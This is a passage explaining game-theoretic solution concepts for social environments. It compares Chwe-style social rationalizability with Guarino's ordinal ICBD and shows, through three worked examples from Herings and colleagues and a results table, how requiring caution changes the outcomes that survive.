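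Their version uses expected payoffs, so it requires utility functions, although Chwe's framework uses only rankings. Guarino replaces strong rationalizability with ICBD, so an analyst needs to know only what each coalition can do and how its members rank the outcomes.

By Proposition 9, at least one outcome always survives this ordinal version. For each limit on the number of stages, ICBD leaves every player at least one strategy, so at least one outcome is possible. Because there are finitely many outcomes, at least one must be possible for infinitely many limits.

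Not every solution for social environments has this property. Herings and colleagues describe an environment in which each of two people can move from a bad status quo to their own favourite outcome, and both people prefer either outcome to the status quo. An earlier solution by Licun Xue gives no prediction for this status quo. But Proposition 9 does not show that the surviving outcomes are few or reasonable.

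### What caution adds

Social rationalizability also differs from ICBD in requiring caution. In every round, individuals must give positive probability to every strategy that remains for the others and to every ranking the dummy player might use. Three environments from Herings and colleagues, each with o0 as the original status quo, show how much this requirement matters.

- **One person's choice.** Ann gets 1 from o0 and can move to o1, which gives her 2, or to o2, which gives her 3.
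- **A chain of moves.** Ann can move from o0 to o1, Bob can then move to o2, and Carol can then move to o3. From o0 to o3, Ann's payoffs are 1, 2, 0 and 0, and Bob's are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Carol always gets 0.
- **A joint move.** Ann and Bob can move together from o0, which gives both 0, to o1, o2 or o3. Ann gets 1, 2 and 3 from these, and Bob gets 2, 1 and 3.

Herings and colleagues calculated the first two columns of results below. The last column follows from applying ICBD to the same games.

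| | Largest consistent set | Social rationalizability | ICBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One person's choice** | o1, o2 | o2 | o1, o2 |
| **A chain of moves** | o1, o2, o3 | o0 | all four |
| **A joint move** | o1, o2, o3 | o3 | all four |

In the first environment, Ann can agree to both moves if she is certain that the dummy player ranks the move to o2 first. If she is wrong, she ends up at o1. A cautious Ann gives the other ranking some probability, so she agrees only to the move to o2.

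In the chain, Bob gets 0 if he stays at o1. Moving to o2 also gives him 0 if Carol stays there, but 1 if she moves on. A cautious Bob therefore moves, which would leave Ann with 0, so she stays at o0. Under ICBD, Bob may be certain that Carol will stay, which makes him indifferent. Ann can then hope that he stays at o1, so ICBD deletes nothing.

In the joint move, Ann may block even o3 under ICBD, although it is best for both, because she may be certain that Bob will block everything. Caution rules this out, because agreeing to o3 never hurts her and might help. Once each knows that the other will agree to o3, agreeing to any other move only creates a risk that the dummy player will choose it, so both agree only to o3. Herings and colleagues prove that this happens for any number of people and outcomes if a move requires everyone's agreement, every move improves on the status quo for everyone,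 and one outcome is best for all.

Without caution, the ordinal version therefore loses much of what made social rationalizability attractive. Guarino notes that the definition of ICBD can be modified to include caution, and a lemma in the paper's appendix shows how to do this without utility functions. At each information set, we test for weak dominance against the full set of the opponents' remaining strategies, instead of considering every subset. A strategy passes this test exactly when it is optimal at every information set it allows, for some utility function that fits the player's ranking and some beliefs that give all the opponents' remaining strategies positive probability. In the three environments above, repeating this test leaves exactly the outcomes that social rationalizability selects.
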